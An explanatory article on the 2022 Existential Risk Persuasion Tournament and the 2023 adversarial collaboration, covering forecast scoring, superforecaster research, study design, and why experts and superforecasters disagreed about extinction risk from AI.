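# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk

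## Superforecasters, domain experts and the idea of adversarial collaboration

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or go extinct by 2100, with questions on nuclear weapons, disease and artificial intelligence (AI). Some were domain experts, who specialised in one of these dangers or in existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion changed few minds. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tried again to resolve the disagreement in April and May 2023, with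 22 people and a more demanding procedure called adversarial collaboration. The two sides still ended far apart, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Both studies report forecasts from people whose judgment deserves some weight, but neither can show who is right about 2100. How much weight their judgment deserves depends on how researchers measure forecasting skill and on how well that skill carries over to questions like these.

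### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that someone can later check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old predictions and found many that nobody could score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. A forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, and it was somewhat too high.

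Even a precise forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on its own, so researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who says 90% and scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

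The Brier score is a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and playing safe with 50% worsens it to 0.25. The average score over many questions can be split into parts, including calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they put at 10% happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who answers every question with the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past, can be well calibrated and still have no resolution.

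The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities for very rare events. If one person says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the event does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference that would be negligible in any average. If the event does happen, the logarithmic score is −ln(f), where f is the forecast probability. It separates the two forecasts much better (4.6 against 6.9) and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%. But this only helps once a few of the rare events have occurred.

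### Who the superforecasters are

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting experts' forecasts of world politics in the 1980s for the Expert Political Judgment project. Specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields, and on matters such as changes of leader they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates. Tetlock and colleagues reject the conclusion many readers drew, that experts do no better than a chimp throwing darts.

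Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. At the end of each year it put the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers, called superforecasters, into elite teams.

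Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters chosen from a field of thousands stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy should have fallen the following year. The researchers concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Their accuracy depended on ability and thinking style, but also on motivation and the company of other good forecasters. The project's researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that a one-hour course in probability and working in teams also seemed to improve predictions.

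The largest later comparison, *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), covers 108 questions over six years on elections, economics, COVID-19 and similar topics. It compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of a public forecasting site, using only forecasts made on the same question on the same day so that neither group had the advantage of more recent news. The superforecasters averaged 0.166 and the public 0.259 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The superforecasters were also much better calibrated. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public.

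These differences are large, and the matching by day was carefully designed. But Karvetski wrote the paper for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and the comparison group was open to anyone who signed up. The average member of the public answered fewer than three of the 108 questions. The result is good evidence that superforecasters beat casual amateurs, but it tells us little about whether they beat people who study a subject for a living, which is the comparison that matters for AI.

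A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 has a horizon of 78 years, whereas most previous evidence on this kind of forecasting covers horizons of zero to two years, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Muehlhauser reports that most forecasts in the original project were for events one to six months away, and Karvetski's questions were open for 214 days on average.

### What is known about longer horizons

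Tetlock and colleagues have the best direct evidence, though it is thin. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups (13 people, then 34) how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than non-specialists (average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057). They also beat forecasts from base rates, even though the base rates were calculated with hindsight. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference (0.097 against 0.092). Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked on both topics, and accuracy fell faster on borders.

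So some long-range forecasting is possible, at least on slow-moving matters. But the people who did well in that study were specialists. The non-specialists they beat were not superforecasters, and nobody has yet measured how accurate superforecasters are over decades. The researchers also chose kinds of event that happen between 5% and 25% of the time over 25 years, whereas human extinction has never happened.

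This result is especially hard to apply to existential risk because a single extreme event can overturn a ranking of forecasters based on decades of ordinary events. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

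People tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates over long periods. If an event has a constant and independent risk f each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war therefore becomes 63.4% over a century, and an annual risk of one in a thousand becomes about 7.5% between 2022 and 2100. That mistake could in principle explain part of a disagreement about 2100, though forecasters used to working with probabilities should be less prone to it.

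### Why nobody can settle the 2100 question by waiting

The most obvious difficulty is that governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI long before 2100. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish the two camps, because someone who put extinction at 3% gave survival a 97% chance, and someone who put it at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance. An observer who initially trusted both forecasters equally, and then saw humanity survive to 2100, should move from 50% to just under 51% in favour of the more optimistic one. Telling them apart by outcomes alone would take hundreds of similar worlds.

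The lack of a known outcome may also change how people forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as embarrassing feedback became a more distant prospect. FRI tried to restore some discipline with reciprocal scoring. On questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and FRI rewarded those who predicted the others best. These predictions can be scored within months, but a whole group can be wrong. Hadshar, in a summary written jointly with FRI, cites evidence that people who score well on this measure also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether this also holds for long-range forecasts.

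That leaves a forecaster's record on other questions as a proxy. The argument for using it is that good habits, such as starting from base rates, changing one's mind in small steps and keeping wishes apart from expectations, should carry over to new subjects. But those habits were shown to work on questions such as elections and exchange rates, where there is a past to consult, and they might mislead when something new arrives. Experts know the technology, but hardly any have a measured record as forecasters, and people who think a danger is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it. Hadshar says there is limited evidence on which group to trust here, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events.

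### Adversarial collaboration

Argument may help decide between two groups when outcomes cannot. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for work on errors of judgment, proposed adversarial collaboration, in which scholars who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. He meant it as an alternative to the usual academic quarrel, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and neither gives way. In a well-known early example from 2001, Kahneman and his opponent Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, tested whether people still make a famous error about probability when the question is phrased in terms of frequencies.

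Tetlock and colleagues at Pennsylvania adopted adversarial collaboration. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, each side must show that it can "fairly characterize, not caricature, the views of the other". Before seeing any data, the two sides then agree on what kinds of evidence would move each towards the other's position. The order matters because, once a result is in, either side can usually find a reason to call the test unfair.

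*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example from political psychology. Its team included Tetlock and scholars with three rival views on whether conservatives, extremists or nobody in particular clings hardest to their beliefs. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded every one that any of them thought flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence against it, which they tested by having participants rate a political statement, see evidence for it and rate it again. A moderator with no published stake in the dispute did all the analysis. In two studies with 6,181 participants, ideology mattered very little.

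Even there, the rivals did not agree in advance how large an effect would have to be to count. They left that for discussion afterwards, so the method leaves some room for interpretation. But they could run an experiment and have the answer soon after, whereas no experiment can show whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. FRI instead had the two sides look for events, mostly by 2030, that would change their estimates. It called questions about such events cruxes. The two sides still agree in advance on what evidence would matter, but they have to wait years for it.

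### FRI, its funder and the AI safety field

FRI is a research organisation that studies forecasting methods and applies them to policy questions. Tetlock is affiliated with it and co-authored the main reports on both studies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the collaboration. It has long supported this line of research. It recommended a $500,000 grant for Tetlock's forecasting work in March 2016, and Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, announced that forecasting had become one of its official funding areas.

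Open Philanthropy is also a major funder of work on the dangers of AI, and its staff recommended some of the people who argued the concerned side in 2023, so its involvement went beyond funding. But somebody has to find able advocates for a debate of this kind, and FRI recruited the skeptics from its own tournament.

The "AI safety field" here means the researchers, evaluators and funders who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that people can no longer control. It includes people who study alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), organisations such as METR that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and generalist researchers at groups like Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Many people in the field belong to or have ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.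 The field is much smaller than AI research as a whole. It also differs from the tournament's "domain experts", who also included AI researchers from industrial and academic laboratories and specialists in other risks.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Writers on these subjects use the same words for quite different events. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that one pair of authors would call a disaster a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, which today is about 80 times higher.

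FRI's two studies also differ from each other. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that the species died out or that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The collaboration asked about existential catastrophe: either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", beginning before 2100, in which for at least a million years the population stays below 1 million or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars. (World output in 2022 was roughly a hundred times that.)

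Neither study's definition of the worst case contains the other's, as a few imagined outcomes show.

| What happens before 2100 | Catastrophe (2022) | Extinction (2022) | Existential catastrophe (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people die in one year, and the population recovers | Yes | No | No |
| All but 4,000 people die in one year, and their descendants rebuild within a few thousand years | Yes | Yes | No |
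| The population falls to 500,000 in one year and stays there for a million years | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems take control of the world for good, while billions of people live on in comfort | No | No | No |

The last row matters because many people in the AI safety field count a permanent loss of control as a disaster in itself. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could well cover that case. Hadshar notes that this definition is strictly broader than the tournament's, and that Ord's estimates run to 2120. Ord's estimates can therefore be higher than the tournament's forecasts even if he and the forecasters agree about what AI will do.

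The same caution applies to comparisons between FRI's own studies. AI experts in 2022 gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, and the concerned group in 2023 finished at 20% for existential catastrophe. The two groups had different members and answered different questions, and FRI had picked the second group because it expected them to give high estimates. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that experts grew more alarmed in the year GPT-4 came out.

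## The 2022 tournament: forecasts made in teams for prizes

The tournament began as a grant application in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of existential risk in a book, *The Precipice*, and some people were claiming to have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at FRI, looked for a systematic survey of what many experts believed about such risks but could not find one (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The team then spent about six months writing definitions, because "AI risk" in earlier work could mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

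### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report. The two numbers are reversed in the institute's forum summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, apparently by mistake. Karger remembered about 100 superforecasters and 80 to 100 experts, which fits the full report a little better.

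To find experts, FRI approached people at universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked its contacts to spread the word. Around 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged from publications and work history who was an expert and in which field, and a third person settled disagreements. FRI tried to match the mix of experts to the questions, so it admitted more specialists in AI than in climate change. It had only about ten specialists in nuclear weapons.

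Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many people in that movement regard existential risk as a pressing problem, so these experts may have been more worried than experts at large. But Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred working on the dangers to spending 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned FRI down because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. The net effect of these biases is unknown.

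### The four stages

The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023). Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, which covered several dates up to 2100. The other 45 were on topics such as the cost of training AI systems and the future of democracy. Each participant got a random selection of these and could answer more, and a few answered all of them.

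Participants first answered the questions independently. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. Team members discussed the questions on an online platform and revised their answers. FRI then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two groups argued with each other for the first time. In the last stage, each merged team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons as well as numbers throughout, and wrote more than five million words in total.

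Since the first answers were private, FRI could compare them with the final ones to see whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind.

### Paying for accuracy, persuasion and predictions of other people

FRI set aside part of its grant to reward forecasters in 2024 and again in 2030 for accuracy on near-term questions, measured with a proper scoring rule. It also rewarded persuasion. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

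The prospect of $10 in 2100 is unlikely to make anyone think harder today. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants could earn money by predicting what the superforecasters and the experts in the relevant field would say, but not for their own probabilities.

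The argument for doing this is roughly that the way to better predict what a panel of careful forecasters will say about an event is to think harder about the event itself. The panel is looking at the same evidence and trying to get the answer right, so someone who thinks the true chance is 2% would, with no other information, naturally guess that the panel will say 2%. Who is on the panel matters a great deal. Karger gave the example of predicting what a random person in New York would say about a complicated topic, where the safest answer may be 50% whatever the truth is.

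The argument also fails when a forecaster thinks the panel is mistaken. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, but expected the superforecasters to say less than 1%, would earn the most by predicting less than 1%. That's a good reason to collect people's own beliefs separately, as FRI did. But the tournament's best-known numbers, including the 3% and 0.38% for extinction from AI, come from those separate answers, and FRI offered no reward for their accuracy.

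Karger and colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500, who forecast questions whose answers would soon be known. One group had no incentive, another could earn money for being right, and the third could earn it for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group without. This is encouraging, but on short-range questions like these, anyone who predicts superforecasters well will tend to be right too.

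The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this as a reason to trust the tournament's superforecasters on AI. The commenter also suggests that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, may have spent longer on the question than the superforecasters and may have more technical knowledge.

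The pattern could arise because people assume that others think much as they do. Someone who put the risk at 30% would then overestimate a median of 0.38% by many percentage points, while someone who put it at 0.01% would miss it by less than half a point. This would fit Karger and colleagues' finding that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People with low estimates could do well on this measure without understanding AI any better, so the result is weak evidence about who is right, at least until researchers can compare it with accuracy on questions that have resolved.

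### The final forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. In the AI rows, "experts" means AI specialists only, and in the nuclear row it means nuclear risk specialists. The rows for all causes include experts of every kind.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
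| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 0 | about 1 |
| Extinction from all causes | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from all causes | 20% | 9.05% | 11 | 2.2 |

The superforecasters thought pandemics posed less risk than AI. Their median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%. Their median probability of catastrophe was 0.8% from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one.

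The disagreement about AI stands out more in percentage points than in ratios. Specialists in AI and in nuclear war both gave probabilities of extinction seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but the gap for AI was more than five times as wide in absolute terms. Which measure matters more depends on how the forecasts are used. Karger pointed out that a cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so an eightfold difference in probability produces an eightfold difference in the result. For a government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, the absolute figures matter more, because the experts' forecast of 12% was above that limit and the superforecasters' forecast of about 2% was already below it.

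The groups agreed almost exactly on the risk from asteroids and similar dangers, the one category for which the geological and astronomical record gives a usable base rate. This counts against an idea Karger had before the tournament, that experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handled small probabilities badly. *Extinction of the human species* similarly distinguishes extremely rare events, for which some evidence exists, from entirely unprecedented ones, for which researchers mostly have to rely on experts' judgment. AI clearly belongs in the second category.

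The experts and superforecasters seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. These ratios are only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any actual person's conditional probability. The superforecasters put a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, higher than one from AI, but thought it very unlikely that nobody would survive.

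The relative gap was also widest for the near future. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. For 2050, the specialists' figure was 5%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.73%.

FRI reported fairly narrow confidence intervals around its medians. For extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the bottom. These intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates the group's median forecast. Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the future may have been far greater.

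### Agreement about what AI will be able to do

People who disagreed about the danger often expected similar technical progress. The median expert expected a system to have a long list of demanding abilities in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2060. The median expert expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the median superforecaster by 2050. Experts thought the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost about $65 million, and superforecasters about $35 million. In 2024, Karger already expected both estimates to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

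FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few near-term questions on which their median forecasts differed much. This makes it harder to settle their disagreement about AI risk by checking whose near-term forecasts come true. Karger compared the problem to standing near the start of a curve that may stay flat or rise exponentially, when the two possibilities still look alike.

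The two groups disagreed about economic growth, however. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy that abruptly has more reason to worry about losing control of it than someone who expects capable AI to spread slowly, with regulators keeping up. Karger thought this difference partly explained the disagreement about risk.

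### How little the discussion changed

The AI experts' median forecast of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the medians shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Both medians fell, though. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' starting position, so all of the narrowing came from the experts. If the discussion caused the narrowing, the skeptical arguments were more persuasive. But Karger warned against reading much into the change. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not, because the participants had spent months arguing in teams. News during those months could also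 have moved the experts.

Dropout is a more serious problem for any claim about persuasion. According to figures that readers discussed under the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their forecasts much, and that the final medians were still representative of the people who had signed up. That is plausible given how little the others changed theirs, but nobody can check it.

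FRI could not measure convergence on the other 45 questions because too few people had answered them both early and late. Karger considered this a design flaw. He said persuasion was "largely a wash" on the main risk questions.

### Complaints from participants and readers

Several participants described the tournament as a chore. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. This participant said they often waited more than a week for a response and no longer remembered the details well by then. They described their team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant said they had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls instead.

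Karger, who had followed the discussions as they happened, agreed that the quality varied. He thought some exchanges were excellent, but others sounded to him like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange he described, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two got no further. In better exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had missed, and the other changed their forecast.

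He replied that critics can say of any study that participants should have spent more time, and that no earlier study of these questions had got as much from experts and superforecasters. Both points are fair, but they don't answer the complaint. If the discussion was superficial, its failure to change minds is weak evidence about the strength of the arguments. FRI needed a more intensive study to find out, and the 2023 collaboration was partly an attempt at one.

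Participants also complained that they met few people who really knew machine learning, and that many of the others had little previous exposure to the arguments about AI. The recruitment method makes this believable. An applicant could qualify as an AI expert through publications or think-tank work without ever having trained a model. Most superforecasters had spent years following elections and wars, and public interest in advanced AI was still limited when the tournament closed, a month before the release of ChatGPT. But superforecasters are supposed to be good at learning about unfamiliar subjects and weighing expert opinion, and they had experts on their teams. Ignorance of AI may explain their low initial forecasts, but it less easily explains why those forecasts remained low.

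FRI's background notes on AI may also have influenced the forecasts. They quoted Ord's estimate of 10% and a similar one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Some people suspected that participants treated these as the highest estimates a sensible person could give, and were reluctant to go higher. If so, the notes would have lowered the highest forecasts, though they could also have raised the lowest ones.

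One reader of the announcement suggested that personality might explain part of the gap. Joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an academic, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. FRI did not give participants personality tests, so this is a guess. Links with effective altruism cannot explain the whole gap. Ord is one of the best-known people in that movement, yet the nuclear specialists' median for extinction was more than five times his figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

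Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. One worry is that this might reflect a general optimism or pessimism about the world. The pattern might also be reasonable, since advances in AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and a society that manages one danger badly may manage others badly too. Karger said the tournament provided no way to tell these explanations apart.

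The problem of weak incentives is harder to dismiss. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They took this as support for their suggestion about confirming evidence and distant feedback, but someone who expected AI progress to stay manageable for a decade or two and then accelerate would have good reason to give the same pattern of forecasts.

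### How the answer format changes the answer

FRI also asked several hundred members of the public about the same dangers through the survey platform Prolific. Their median forecast was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from all causes. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, which briefly made Karger wonder what the tournament had added.

The researchers then asked the same people again, but first showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities, and had them answer in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. The respondents had learned nothing new about AI, but their median for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000. Their median for extinction from all causes fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of about 750,000.

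People who write "2%" may mean only "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Most people rarely have to tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and a percentage scale makes them more likely to pick a familiar number.

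But the lower answers are not obviously better. When FRI repeated the exercise without the least likely example, several respondents chose whichever example was now at the bottom of the list. They may have meant only that extinction seemed less likely than anything else listed, which doesn't translate into a particular probability. The experiment also changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. One reader of the announcement attributed the lower answers to the switch to odds, since people mostly see odds in connection with lotteries and other long shots, while another expected the examples to matter more.

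Examples may help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer, and stings have a base rate, unlike existential catastrophes, but it shows how researchers could test different ways of asking. Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of the 2022 report on judging existential risk, was leading a larger experiment of this kind.

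As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the format experiment with experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even if the effect on superforecasters were a thousand times weaker than on the public, it would still change their estimates enormously. The answers about asteroids count somewhat in the participants' favour, because both groups gave 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and so were willing to write down very small percentages when they thought the evidence called for them. It is still unknown whether they would have given lower figures for AI in a different format.

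### What follows for anyone who wants to use the numbers

Clancy studied whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the risks of new technology. He called the tournament the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes but noted that this did not make its forecasts correct. Some of his conclusions depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

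In such cases, Karger advises running the calculation with both. If the answer stays the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, and if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. With a world population of 8 billion, the experts' 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save 24 million lives in expectation on the first figure and 3 million on the second. Many policies would be worth their cost either way. With the public's revised estimate of 1 in 30 million, however, the same policy would save about 27 lives. For such decisions, the unsolved problem of how to ask about small probabilities could matter far more than whether to use the experts' or the superforecasters' forecast.

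Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. Both groups' forecasts could be too high if people exaggerate small probabilities, or too low if the groups overlook the same things, and averaging their medians would not correct either error.

The tournament is still useful, in a more limited way, as a record of what two groups believed in 2022, using the same definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can now compare those beliefs with events. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how questions that resolve by 2030 should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risk. Such a link would be indirect evidence about who is right, but it may be weak because the two camps made similar near-term forecasts.

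The tournament could not show why the two sides failed to agree. They may have heard each other's best arguments and found them unconvincing, or they may have barely engaged with them on a platform where half of the experts dropped out. In hindsight, Karger would have asked fewer questions and structured the debates more, with help for people stuck on a particular disagreement. FRI made both changes the following spring, when it limited the subject to AI and recruited people from both ends of the range of opinion.

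## The 2023 collaboration: eight weeks of structured debate

Readers of the 2022 results offered two main explanations for the failure to persuade. One was that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough even for a smart person. The other was that the wrong people had made the case for worry. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, admitted forgetting that smart people could think recent AI progress was mostly hype, and so was unprepared to argue with them.

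FRI designed the collaboration partly to test these explanations. It divided the 22 participants equally between a skeptic group and a concerned group.

### Choosing people who disagreed

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed FRI or other participants with well-argued forecasts and a cooperative manner.

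FRI recruited the concerned group from outside the tournament. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said this was partly in response to the complaint that the tournament's experts had not represented the concerned view well. FRI first asked staff at Open Philanthropy to recommend people, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject, such as people at Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It wanted good communicators who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Several recruits also had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so the skeptics were not the only good forecasters in the study.

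The groups were a little less distinct than these thresholds suggest. In their first forecasts of existential catastrophe, two skeptics gave 1.5% and 3%, while three concerned participants gave 10%, 9% and 4%. Those two skeptics had not necessarily changed their minds since 2022, because the new question also covered a permanent collapse of civilisation.

### What the participants did

FRI asked everyone to work 3 to 10 hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most that FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the skeptics had more to read but also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. The skeptics also met deadlines more often and were very communicative by email, which made the researchers wonder whether this group was more conscientious.

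Before the debate, the skeptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent programme of skeptical reading and speakers, so the study was a better test of whether the case for concern could persuade skeptics than of whether skeptical arguments could persuade the concerned.

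Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where FRI's moderators started discussions on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, or just over three per person. Even the skeptics who worked 80 hours were on these calls for only a few of them, and much of the remaining time went into reading, writing on the forum, and proposing and forecasting cruxes.

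### The estimates before and after

The table shows each group's forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.4% | 2.4% to 55% |

Rosenberg and colleagues give the last mean as 23.8%, but the 11 forecasts they list average 23.4%. The lowest initial forecast among the skeptics was a typing error.

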